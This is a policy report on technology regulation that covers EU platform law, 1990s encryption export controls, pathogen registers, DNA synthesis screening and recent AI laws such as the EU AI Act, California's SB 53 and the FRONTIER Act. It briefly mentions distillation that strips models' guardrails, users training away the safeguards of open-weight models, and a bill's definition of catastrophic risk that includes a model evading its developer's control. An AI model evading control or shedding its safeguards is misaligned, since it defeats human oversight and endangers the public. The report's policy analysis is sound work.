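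Google removed its flight-booking box from European search results and began testing further changes. From June 2026 it also let app developers send customers elsewhere to pay, though it still charges 10% on subscriptions bought that way. The Commission called both sets of changes progress, according to *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026). Google says it has to remove features Europeans like, such as live hotel and flight prices. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* quotes its claim that the law "continues to break everyday products". Apple delayed some features in the EU for months, including its AI tools, and blamed the same law.

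A change in conduct doesn't always produce the intended result. To comply with the DMA, Google stopped linking directly from European search results to Google Maps. In *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, Pape and Rossi (2024) compared European countries where the law applies with those where it doesn't. Rival map services gained no noticeable traffic. People searched for "Google Maps" more often instead, so the rule added a step to reaching the same service.

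The DSA relies more on companies' own assessments, which are easy to produce and hard to check. The Commission concluded that AliExpress's risk assessment had overstated how well its controls worked. Investigators found unsafe toys and counterfeit goods still on sale after someone had flagged them. At X, staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a "verified" badge, which the Commission considered too short to verify anyone's identity. Regulators discovered these failures by demanding internal records and examining the services. They would need to do the same kind of checking if a rule required AI developers only to publish a safety plan.

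Outsiders cannot easily judge the Commission's work either. The Commission did not publish its decision on X, and the public could read it only after the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reports that the Commission feared publication would make companies less willing to cooperate. His organisation, EU DisinfoLab, had asked for the document.

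The DMA has also been slower than its drafters planned. Investigations should take about 12 months, but the one into Google took 28. That is still quicker than the EU's older competition case over Google's shopping results, which began in 2010 and led to a fine in 2017. The delay may have been political, since the Trump administration opposes the law and has tied it to trade, but EU officials deny that this affected the timing. The fine in the DMA case was less than 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, so the order to change its services probably matters more to the company than the fine.

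### Two readings of the American record

The case for light rules starts with the success of American companies, which built most of the world's leading platforms. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, attributes this success to their freedom from liability and from strict privacy rules. Lerner (2011) has more direct evidence in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a cable company did not infringe copyright when customers recorded programmes on its servers. Lerner compared investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe and estimated that the ruling brought American firms an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. Investors evidently care whether a host is liable for what its customers do. The app study also supports the case for light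 rules, since many apps disappeared when the rules became stricter.

But a liability shield was not enough to produce a platform as large as Google. The EU has had one since 2000, on the condition that companies act on illegal content they know about, and it has few platforms of comparable size. The United States also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. A shield was not necessary either. China holds platforms responsible for users' posts, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all grew there, though the government helped them by blocking many foreign rivals.

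Critics answer that the light rules lasted too long. An essay in The Spectator blames Congress for treating internet companies as too fragile for ordinary laws. It argues that Amazon would have flourished without favourable tax treatment and that Uber undercut taxi firms largely by avoiding labour laws. Amazon's tax advantage came mostly from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling on mail order, and only partly from the 1998 internet tax law that the essay cites. But the essay is probably right that Amazon would have flourished anyway. *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2018) found that households cut their spending at Amazon by 9.4% when their state made the company collect sales tax. The advantage had taken real business from local shops, but Amazon did not need it to succeed.

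The best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one at a time. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job typically does. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had designed its services to hook children and hidden its research on the harm. The settlement does not prove the claims, but if they were true, the states acted more than a decade after many of the children had begun using the services.

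The record on concentration is mixed. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. In 2025 another judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it. Ordinary competition law applied to both companies throughout, so the Google case is evidence of slow enforcement as much as of a missing statute.

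The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different rules. The best evidence for light rules is about liability for what customers store or publish, while most of the evidence of harm is about the companies' own decisions, such as how to design a feed, what data to collect and whom to exclude from a market. Congress could have kept the liability shield for users' posts and regulated those decisions much earlier. The GDPR studies suggest that this would have prevented some new products, but we cannot tell from them how many of those would have been good.

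### How a model differs from a platform

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provides. A language model generates its own answers, so if it invents a criminal record for a real person, the victim has no other author to sue. During a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text an AI system generates. A developer can reply that the user who wrote the prompt and the people who wrote the training data also contributed. That argument is strongest when the model summarises a web page, and weak when the false statement appears in neither the prompt nor any source.

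The limits of platforms' liability are also changing. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a "blackout challenge", which the girl died attempting. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. If courts hold a company responsible for recommending a video, they have even more reason to hold a developer responsible for text its model generated.

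The strongest argument for shielding platforms from liability therefore applies poorly to AI developers. Congress protected hosts partly because they could not read everything their users wrote. A developer cannot read all of its model's answers in advance either, but it can retrain the model. The argument applies better to a site that hosts other people's models for download, much as a video platform hosts other people's videos.

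European regulators are extending platform law to AI. Besides designating ChatGPT, the Commission ordered Google in July 2026 to give rival AI assistants access to Android functions such as voice activation, and to share search data with AI services that search the web. Google has appealed both orders, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The Commission was also preparing to name Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. Many AI companies rent computing power from these two companies. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change* puts their combined share of the European cloud market at 55%.

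These extensions share some of the video privacy law's awkwardness. A chatbot with as many users as ChatGPT might fall outside the search-engine category if it answered only from its training, although its false answers could do as much damage as ChatGPT's. The EU's separate AI Act partly fills this gap.

User numbers are also a better trigger for regulating some AI harms than others. A popular chatbot's influence on elections or children grows with its audience, as a platform's does. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even with a hundred users, if one of them wants to build it. Platform markets also tend to concentrate, because people join the platforms their friends and customers already use. That pressure is weaker for chatbots, which are useful even to someone whose friends have never tried them, though the cost of chips and training may still keep the number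 of frontier developers small.

Websites that moved to foreign servers after FOSTA still needed American customers to find them, which gave the authorities some chance of blocking payments or seizing domain names. Any rule on AI developers could be harder to enforce, because the authorities would have no such chance against someone running a downloaded model at home.

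## Encryption and synthetic DNA: case reports of controls on suppliers

Long before anyone could download a language model, the United States tried to control encryption software, which people could copy and run at home. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments have also tried to keep dangerous biological material from people who might misuse it, by registering laboratories and asking companies that make DNA to check their orders. There are no long data series on deaths or costs for these controls, as there are for cars and reactors, so the evidence comes from court records, audits and accounts of particular failures.

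### Encryption as a munition

Before computers, few people outside armies and embassies had much use for strong encryption. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes how progress in computing in the 1950s and 1960s made advanced ciphers practical, and how American businesses saw the value of networked computers by the 1970s. A few academic mathematicians and engineers then began serious research on encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, sought authority to control the spread of this research, and the FBI later joined the effort.

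The US government controlled encryption mainly through export law. The State Department listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and fighter jets, so a company needed an arms export licence to sell it abroad. This was a developer-level rule, and Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

From 1992 the American government quickly approved exports of some products if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each further bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. It found a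 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard, in 56 hours.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip to let people have strong encryption without shutting out the police. The chip, designed by the NSA, would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's master key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the administration planned to use export controls to push manufacturers towards it, as Discourse Magazine recounts.

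Critics objected that anyone who discovered or stole the government's means of access could use it too. Mondaq's *From Clipper Chips To Claude* also finds this argument in later disputes, such as Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a different flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators recover the key, and the receiving chip verified the block with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. The chip would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police could not decode it.

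Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the plan was effectively dead by 1996. Blaze's discovery was only one cause, since foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone when the American government held its keys.

### Publishing code

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether he had illegally exported it, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The government did not generally restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version to rebuild the program there. Other activists printed a few lines of encryption code on T-shirts. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back This Time Over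 AI Models* cites the shirts as evidence of how absurd the rules had become.

The distinction between paper and software soon reached the courts. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption code but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld the refusal. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. A district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source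 code, without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

While these cases continued, the administration gradually relaxed the controls. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates ordinary goods with military uses. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1997 Congress debated a bill to relax the controls further, and the FBI's director lobbied committee members in person against it, according to Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT*. Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt, later of Google, lobbied for looser controls, according to Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars*. The administration announced a broad relaxation in September 1999. From January 2000 companies could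 sell encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government.

### Why the controls failed

A government can use licensing to stop a company from shipping a product, but it cannot recall a program that thousands of people have already copied. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. In 1999, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. By then the export rules mainly determined whether foreign customers bought encryption from American companies.

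The controls also made some Americans less safe. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, but many Americans installed the weak version because it was easier to get. Web servers had to support weak encryption so that foreign customers could connect, and engineers often left it switched on after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that someone intercepting a connection could trick many browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys, which by then cost about $100 to break. The flaw, called FREAK, affected about a quarter of all web servers that used encryption. By March 2016 researchers had found two more attacks that exploited remnants of the export-era encryption. Engineers could have removed the weak options in 2000, so regulators are not solely to blame. But the harm lasted 15 years longer than the rule, which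 is a serious failing if regulation is judged by how easily a government can correct its mistakes.

The controls may still have achieved some of what the NSA wanted, which was to keep reading foreign communications. Even a few years' delay in the spread of strong encryption would have helped. The agency does not publish what it learned from weakly encrypted messages, so outsiders know much more about the policy's harms than its benefits.

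The effects of lifting the controls are disputed too. Signal's *NDSS Keynote*, a speech from the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, argues that campaigners in the 1990s made a strategic mistake by trusting industry and treating the government as the only threat to people's rights. It connects their 1999 victory with the later growth of commercial surveillance. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024) questions this connection, asking why encryption law should explain Amazon's growth when customers simply liked a convenient shop with fast delivery. Bernstein was a party to the dispute, but his question is a good one. Encrypted pages did not reach half of those loaded in the Firefox browser until around 2017, so the legal change cannot have transformed the web quickly. Even a detailed history of one country can't show what would have happened if the controls had stayed in place.

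### Encryption as a warning about AI

In September 2026 Sinofsky, who used to run Windows at Microsoft, applied this history to AI in an essay, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*. He argues that the American government has a history of controlling technology and abusing it, and gives encryption as an example. In a July interview, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he had already argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it. The interview appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the investor for which Perault wrote. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, draws a narrower lesson from Sinofsky's essay. He argues that rules written before people agree on how a technology fails tend to fix the wrong problem and are very hard to remove.

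The export-grade leftovers are good evidence for Neely's point. They are weaker evidence against all controls on AI developers, because today's leading AI models are supplied differently from encryption software. Anyone with a copy of PGP had the whole product, whereas customers of a closed model get only its answers, because the developer keeps the weights and sells access. The American government never managed to withdraw PGP, but the export controls of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's closed models offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The episode shows that such a control can take effect, though not that it was wise. Sinofsky's worry about abuse becomes more serious when the control works.

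Closed models are also vulnerable to copying. In distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the logic of publicly available frontier models without breaking into Pentagon systems. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that Chinese companies were "effectively copying" American models for a fraction of the price and removing their guardrails. Sinofsky considers the arguments for government intervention against distillation short-sighted and technically weak.

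Distillation is harder and less exact than copying an encryption program, which cost almost nothing and produced a perfect copy. A distilled model may lack some of the original's abilities, and the imitator still needs chips, engineers and a model of its own to train. The original developer may also notice the unusual volume of questions and block the account.

### Registering dangerous pathogens

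Biological controls begin with material that is much harder to copy than software. In 1995 an American named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded the next year by requiring laboratories to register before they sent or received certain pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the requirement to every laboratory that possessed a listed pathogen.

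Some 230 organisations are now registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and the Department of Agriculture jointly run. Registered organisations must admit inspectors, report losses and releases, and let the FBI check everyone with access. These duties apply whatever the purpose of the research, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a rule on who may hold a model's weights.

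GAO auditors have found large gaps in this oversight. In 2009 they reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, because laboratories had to register only if they held something on the list. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade, believing it was dead. GAO then looked for other cases in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen before using it or sending it out as harmless. The programme knew of 10 between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found 11 more.

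In a 2017 report, GAO criticised the programme's structure because the two agencies that run it also operate laboratories that it oversees. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. GAO also doubted that inspectors were concentrating on the most dangerous activities. Moreover, a register might not have prevented the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, the kind of person a register would have approved, although a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source.

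Other controls work through research grants, as the NIH guidelines did. Since 2017 the health department has required an extra review before it funds research that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. GAO reported in 2023 that the policy did not clearly define which experiments needed this review, and that privately funded research could go unreviewed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this kind, but the pause did not apply to most private research either.

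### Screening orders for DNA

Companies can now manufacture DNA from a sequence that a customer types into a website. Laboratories can therefore sometimes work with an organism's genes without having a sample of it, so a register of samples covers less of the risk. Screening is meant to fill this gap. The supplier compares each order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

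The US government first recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, as voluntary good practice. The industry wrote its own standards, and the government revised its guidance in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. A framework of April 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Recipients could buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and protected their data, as *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains.

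The rule legally bound the buyer, but it changed what suppliers did, because few of them wanted to lose university customers. It did little to constrain private customers, who could still order from a company that did not screen. It also relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, publishes a statement that it complies and promises to update the statement if that changes. The company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. If customers chose suppliers at random, members would screen about four orders in five, but someone planning an attack would look for a supplier that does not screen.

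Researchers have tested screening by placing orders that should have caused concern, and in a 2024 test most of the suppliers filled them. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous variants that screening software missed. A software update then caught most of them. Voluntary screening evidently left large gaps, but some could be closed quickly once found.

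American policy has been uncertain since 5 May 2025, when Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the federal framework for screening DNA synthesis within 90 days. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's demand for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the order as progress because it also called for ways to enforce the rules. In September 2026, 13 months after the deadline, the health department's website still had no new framework. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* told customers to expect stricter screening of short pieces of DNA from October 2026, a date set under the old framework.

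Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 to make screening compulsory. In June, scientists, former White House officials and others asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that heads of the major AI companies agree on the need for stronger screening. Their companies have an interest in this because the cost would fall on a different industry, but that doesn't make the policy bad. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the Council must approve before it becomes binding.

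Even under a national law, some foreign suppliers might not screen their orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. This gives foreign companies a strong reason to comply if they have many American customers, but no reason if they have none.

### Four features of a controllable technology

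Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* includes encryption products and genetic engineering among four precedents for AI. The two differ in how many suppliers a government has to control, how easily people can copy the product, whether foreign suppliers offer an alternative, and whether anyone can recognise the dangerous version. The table compares them with closed AI models and with open ones, whose developers publish the weights.

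| Feature | Encryption in the 1990s | Synthetic DNA | Closed AI model | Open AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Any skilled programmer | Dozens of significant companies | A handful at the frontier | The publisher, then anyone with a copy |
| Copying | Free and perfect | Requires equipment and skill | Requires stealing the weights, or imperfect distillation | Free and perfect |
| Foreign alternatives | Hundreds of products | Some suppliers that do not screen | Rivals some months behind | Several strong Chinese models |
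| Recognising danger | Criminals and banks use the same product | Often possible by comparison with known organisms | The developer can test the model and watch its use | Possible before release; later use is mostly invisible |

Encryption was harder to control than synthetic DNA on every feature compared, so these two cases cannot show which feature mattered most. DNA screening has also not been proven to work. Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthetic DNA, but that could be because screening deters people or because such an attack is very difficult. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. Case reports tend to make controls look worse than they are, because a supplier that refuses a suspicious order rarely learns what the customer would have done with it, whereas a dangerous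 shipment may end up in an auditor's report. Case reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which makes controls look better.

AI fits the two precedents least well in the last row of the table. A DNA supplier can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences, though AI-designed variants are making the list less reliable. An AI developer has no such list of dangerous questions, because a student and an attacker may ask a model the same thing. But it can look at a customer's whole pattern of use, which a seller of encryption software could not.

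### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, rules on the developer can do little, and users can often train away the safeguards at low cost. A government can require tests before publication, but only of developers within its jurisdiction. Some companies both sell closed models and publish open ones. A speaker in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* points out that Google DeepMind releases open models even though Hassabis considers them dangerous because nobody can control them after release.

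American export law has already run into this limit. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could send the weights of closed models trained above a computation threshold, but it exempted open models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Requiring a licence to export a file that anyone abroad could download would have achieved little. But the exemption also let a developer escape the restriction by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the rule's main requirements took effect, that it would rescind the rule, so it is not known whether any developer would have done this.

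The effect of a rule on closed models therefore depends partly on how far open models trail them. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average of three months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. Michael told the senators that the American lead over China was six to twelve months and had recently grown. His figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, though Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. All these estimates are of general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

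Suppose a closed model becomes able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and open models follow six months later. Safeguards on the closed model would keep that help from most people for those six months. After that, protection would depend on other controls, such as DNA screening, which works the same way whether the customer's advice came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Suppliers could update their software within six months, as they did after the Microsoft study, but the American government had failed to replace its screening framework even after 16 months.

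## AI laws and incidents since 2024: what each kind of rule has reached

Officials controlled encryption and synthetic DNA mostly through arms-export law and the conditions of research grants. Since 2024, legislatures have passed laws specifically for AI, some aimed at the companies that train models and others at particular uses. None has a long record yet, but it is already clear which ones survived political opposition and which applied when AI systems caused damage in 2026.

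### Two layers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give the firms that build on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

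The second layer covers uses such as hiring, marking exams and scoring loan applicants, along with AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Most of it was due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved the dates to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance. The amendment also added a narrow ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026.

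The Act's high-risk rules are only partly rules about use. A system's use decides whether they apply, but the heavier duties fall on the firm that supplies it. A firm that sells credit-scoring software must manage its risks, check the training data, keep records and go through a conformity assessment. The bank that buys the software must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and assess the effect on applicants' rights. The delay therefore postponed duties for many software makers as well as their customers. It suggests that rules for a few large companies are easier to start on time than rules for thousands of products that need standards, but it does not show whether makers or users are the better target.

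### Britain's existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law and relies on its existing regulators. At least 13 of them have responsibilities that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They can act on how an organisation uses AI, but the three that gave evidence to Parliament in February 2026 said they had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product before release.

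In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that this was not enough. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee says that British law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, which puts the responsibility on users instead of designers. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to, and the institute has no statutory power. The committee wants a single AI regulator and an AI act with heavier duties for riskier systems.

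The regulators, however, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Equality Act and other laws mostly covered discrimination by AI, but that they lacked money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

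Each side is right about a different harm. A better-funded equality regulator could use its existing powers to investigate an employer whose software rejects older applicants. But no budget increase would let it stop the release of a model that can help someone attack a power grid. More money would also help only where somebody knows that AI was involved, and the committee found that people often don't know.

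The regulators would prefer a body that coordinates their work over one that replaces them. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, share the regulators' doubt that one regulator could know enough about both hospitals and law firms. But a body that tested models before release would need to know more about models than about hospitals, so Britain could create one and leave the existing regulators in charge of uses. The committee took evidence from witnesses but did not compare harm in Britain with harm in countries that have AI laws, so its report shows gaps in legal powers but not how much harm they have caused. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November.

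### Laws in the American states

California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered companies must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits by outside firms.

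These duties are light. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, approves of California's approach but points out that a company can comply without saying anything meaningful. He cites Elon Musk's xAI, whose published plan describes its practices only in general terms. He also expects trouble in Illinois, where the developer will choose and pay its auditor and the law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors could compete to be the least demanding. Bullock works on catastrophic AI risks at LawAI, a legal research group, and favours stronger federal oversight.

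Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI by use, covering systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would have required deployers to assess each system's impact, and both deployers and developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026, but on 14 May that year Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on telling people about the use of AI. By then xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, though no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complains that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. Because the original never took effect, nobody knows whether those requirements would have reduced discrimination.

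### Why some laws lasted

Supporters of developer-level rules could take this as a sign that their approach works better politically, because a law that binds a handful of companies creates fewer opponents than one that binds every employer and lender in the state. But the surviving laws also tend to require less, and industry lobbying may have decided some of the outcomes. Comparing several measures helps to separate these explanations, although classing a law as "light" or "heavy" is a matter of judgement.

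| Measure | Firms covered | Duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Few | Heavy: safety protocols, ability to shut a model down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Few | Light: disclosure, incident reports | In force |
| Utah HB 286 | Few | Light: disclosure, incident reports | Failed in 2026 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Few | Moderate: testing, reducing risks | Enforceable since August 2026 |
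| EU high-risk rules | Many | Heavy: assessments, records, oversight | Postponed |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Many | Heavy: impact assessments, duty of care | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Many | Light: mainly notices | Enacted |

The number of firms a law covers explains its success or failure less well than it first seems to, since SB 1047 and the Utah bill covered only a few developers and still failed. The weight of the duties is a better explanation. Both laws that placed heavy duties on many firms ran into trouble, while Colorado's notice law passed even though it also covered many firms. If the weight of the duties is the main reason, the American record is better evidence of how much legislators were willing to demand than of whom they should regulate.

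Utah is the exception, and politics mattered more there. HB 286 used the same computation threshold as California and would have required safety plans, incident reports and, for popular chatbots that children might use, a child protection plan. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

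Opponents of state AI laws are also well funded. Semafor's *Debatable* reports that the political group Leading the Future started with $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder. But opponents have not always won. Broadband Breakfast reports that an industry association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

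### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed no comparable law, but two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have proposed one. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft on many aspects of AI, and on 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte had argued for regulation by sector as recently as February, and the House task force he chairs had endorsed a "sectoral regulatory structure" in its December 2024 report. The bill departs from that approach only for catastrophic risk and leaves ordinary uses to other laws.

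The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The bill does not cover biased loan decisions, however many people they affect.

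The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about computation thresholds. The bill does not resolve their questions about failed runs and model-generated training text. Further duties depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months.

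| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50M | At least $1B | Publish and follow a risk plan; yearly outside audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5B | At least $10B | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

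The bill therefore combines a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. It adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid a tier by dividing itself into subsidiaries. But a company moves to a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to report regularly on the risks of its internal models, even though all its models would be internal.

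Officials could raise any of these thresholds but could not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants more power, but if training methods improve and a dangerous model needs only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. Under the bill, a plan is good enough if it makes the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure either. The Commerce Department would have to approve each verifier's methods and confirm that the verifier is independent of the industry.

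A verifier that finds a weakness can recommend a correction, and the company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. Bullock had criticised the June draft because a company might meet such procedural duties without acting on the advice. The July text still requires a response but does not clearly require the company to follow the recommendation. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. By Shavell's reasoning, verifiers with so little legal liability need close supervision.

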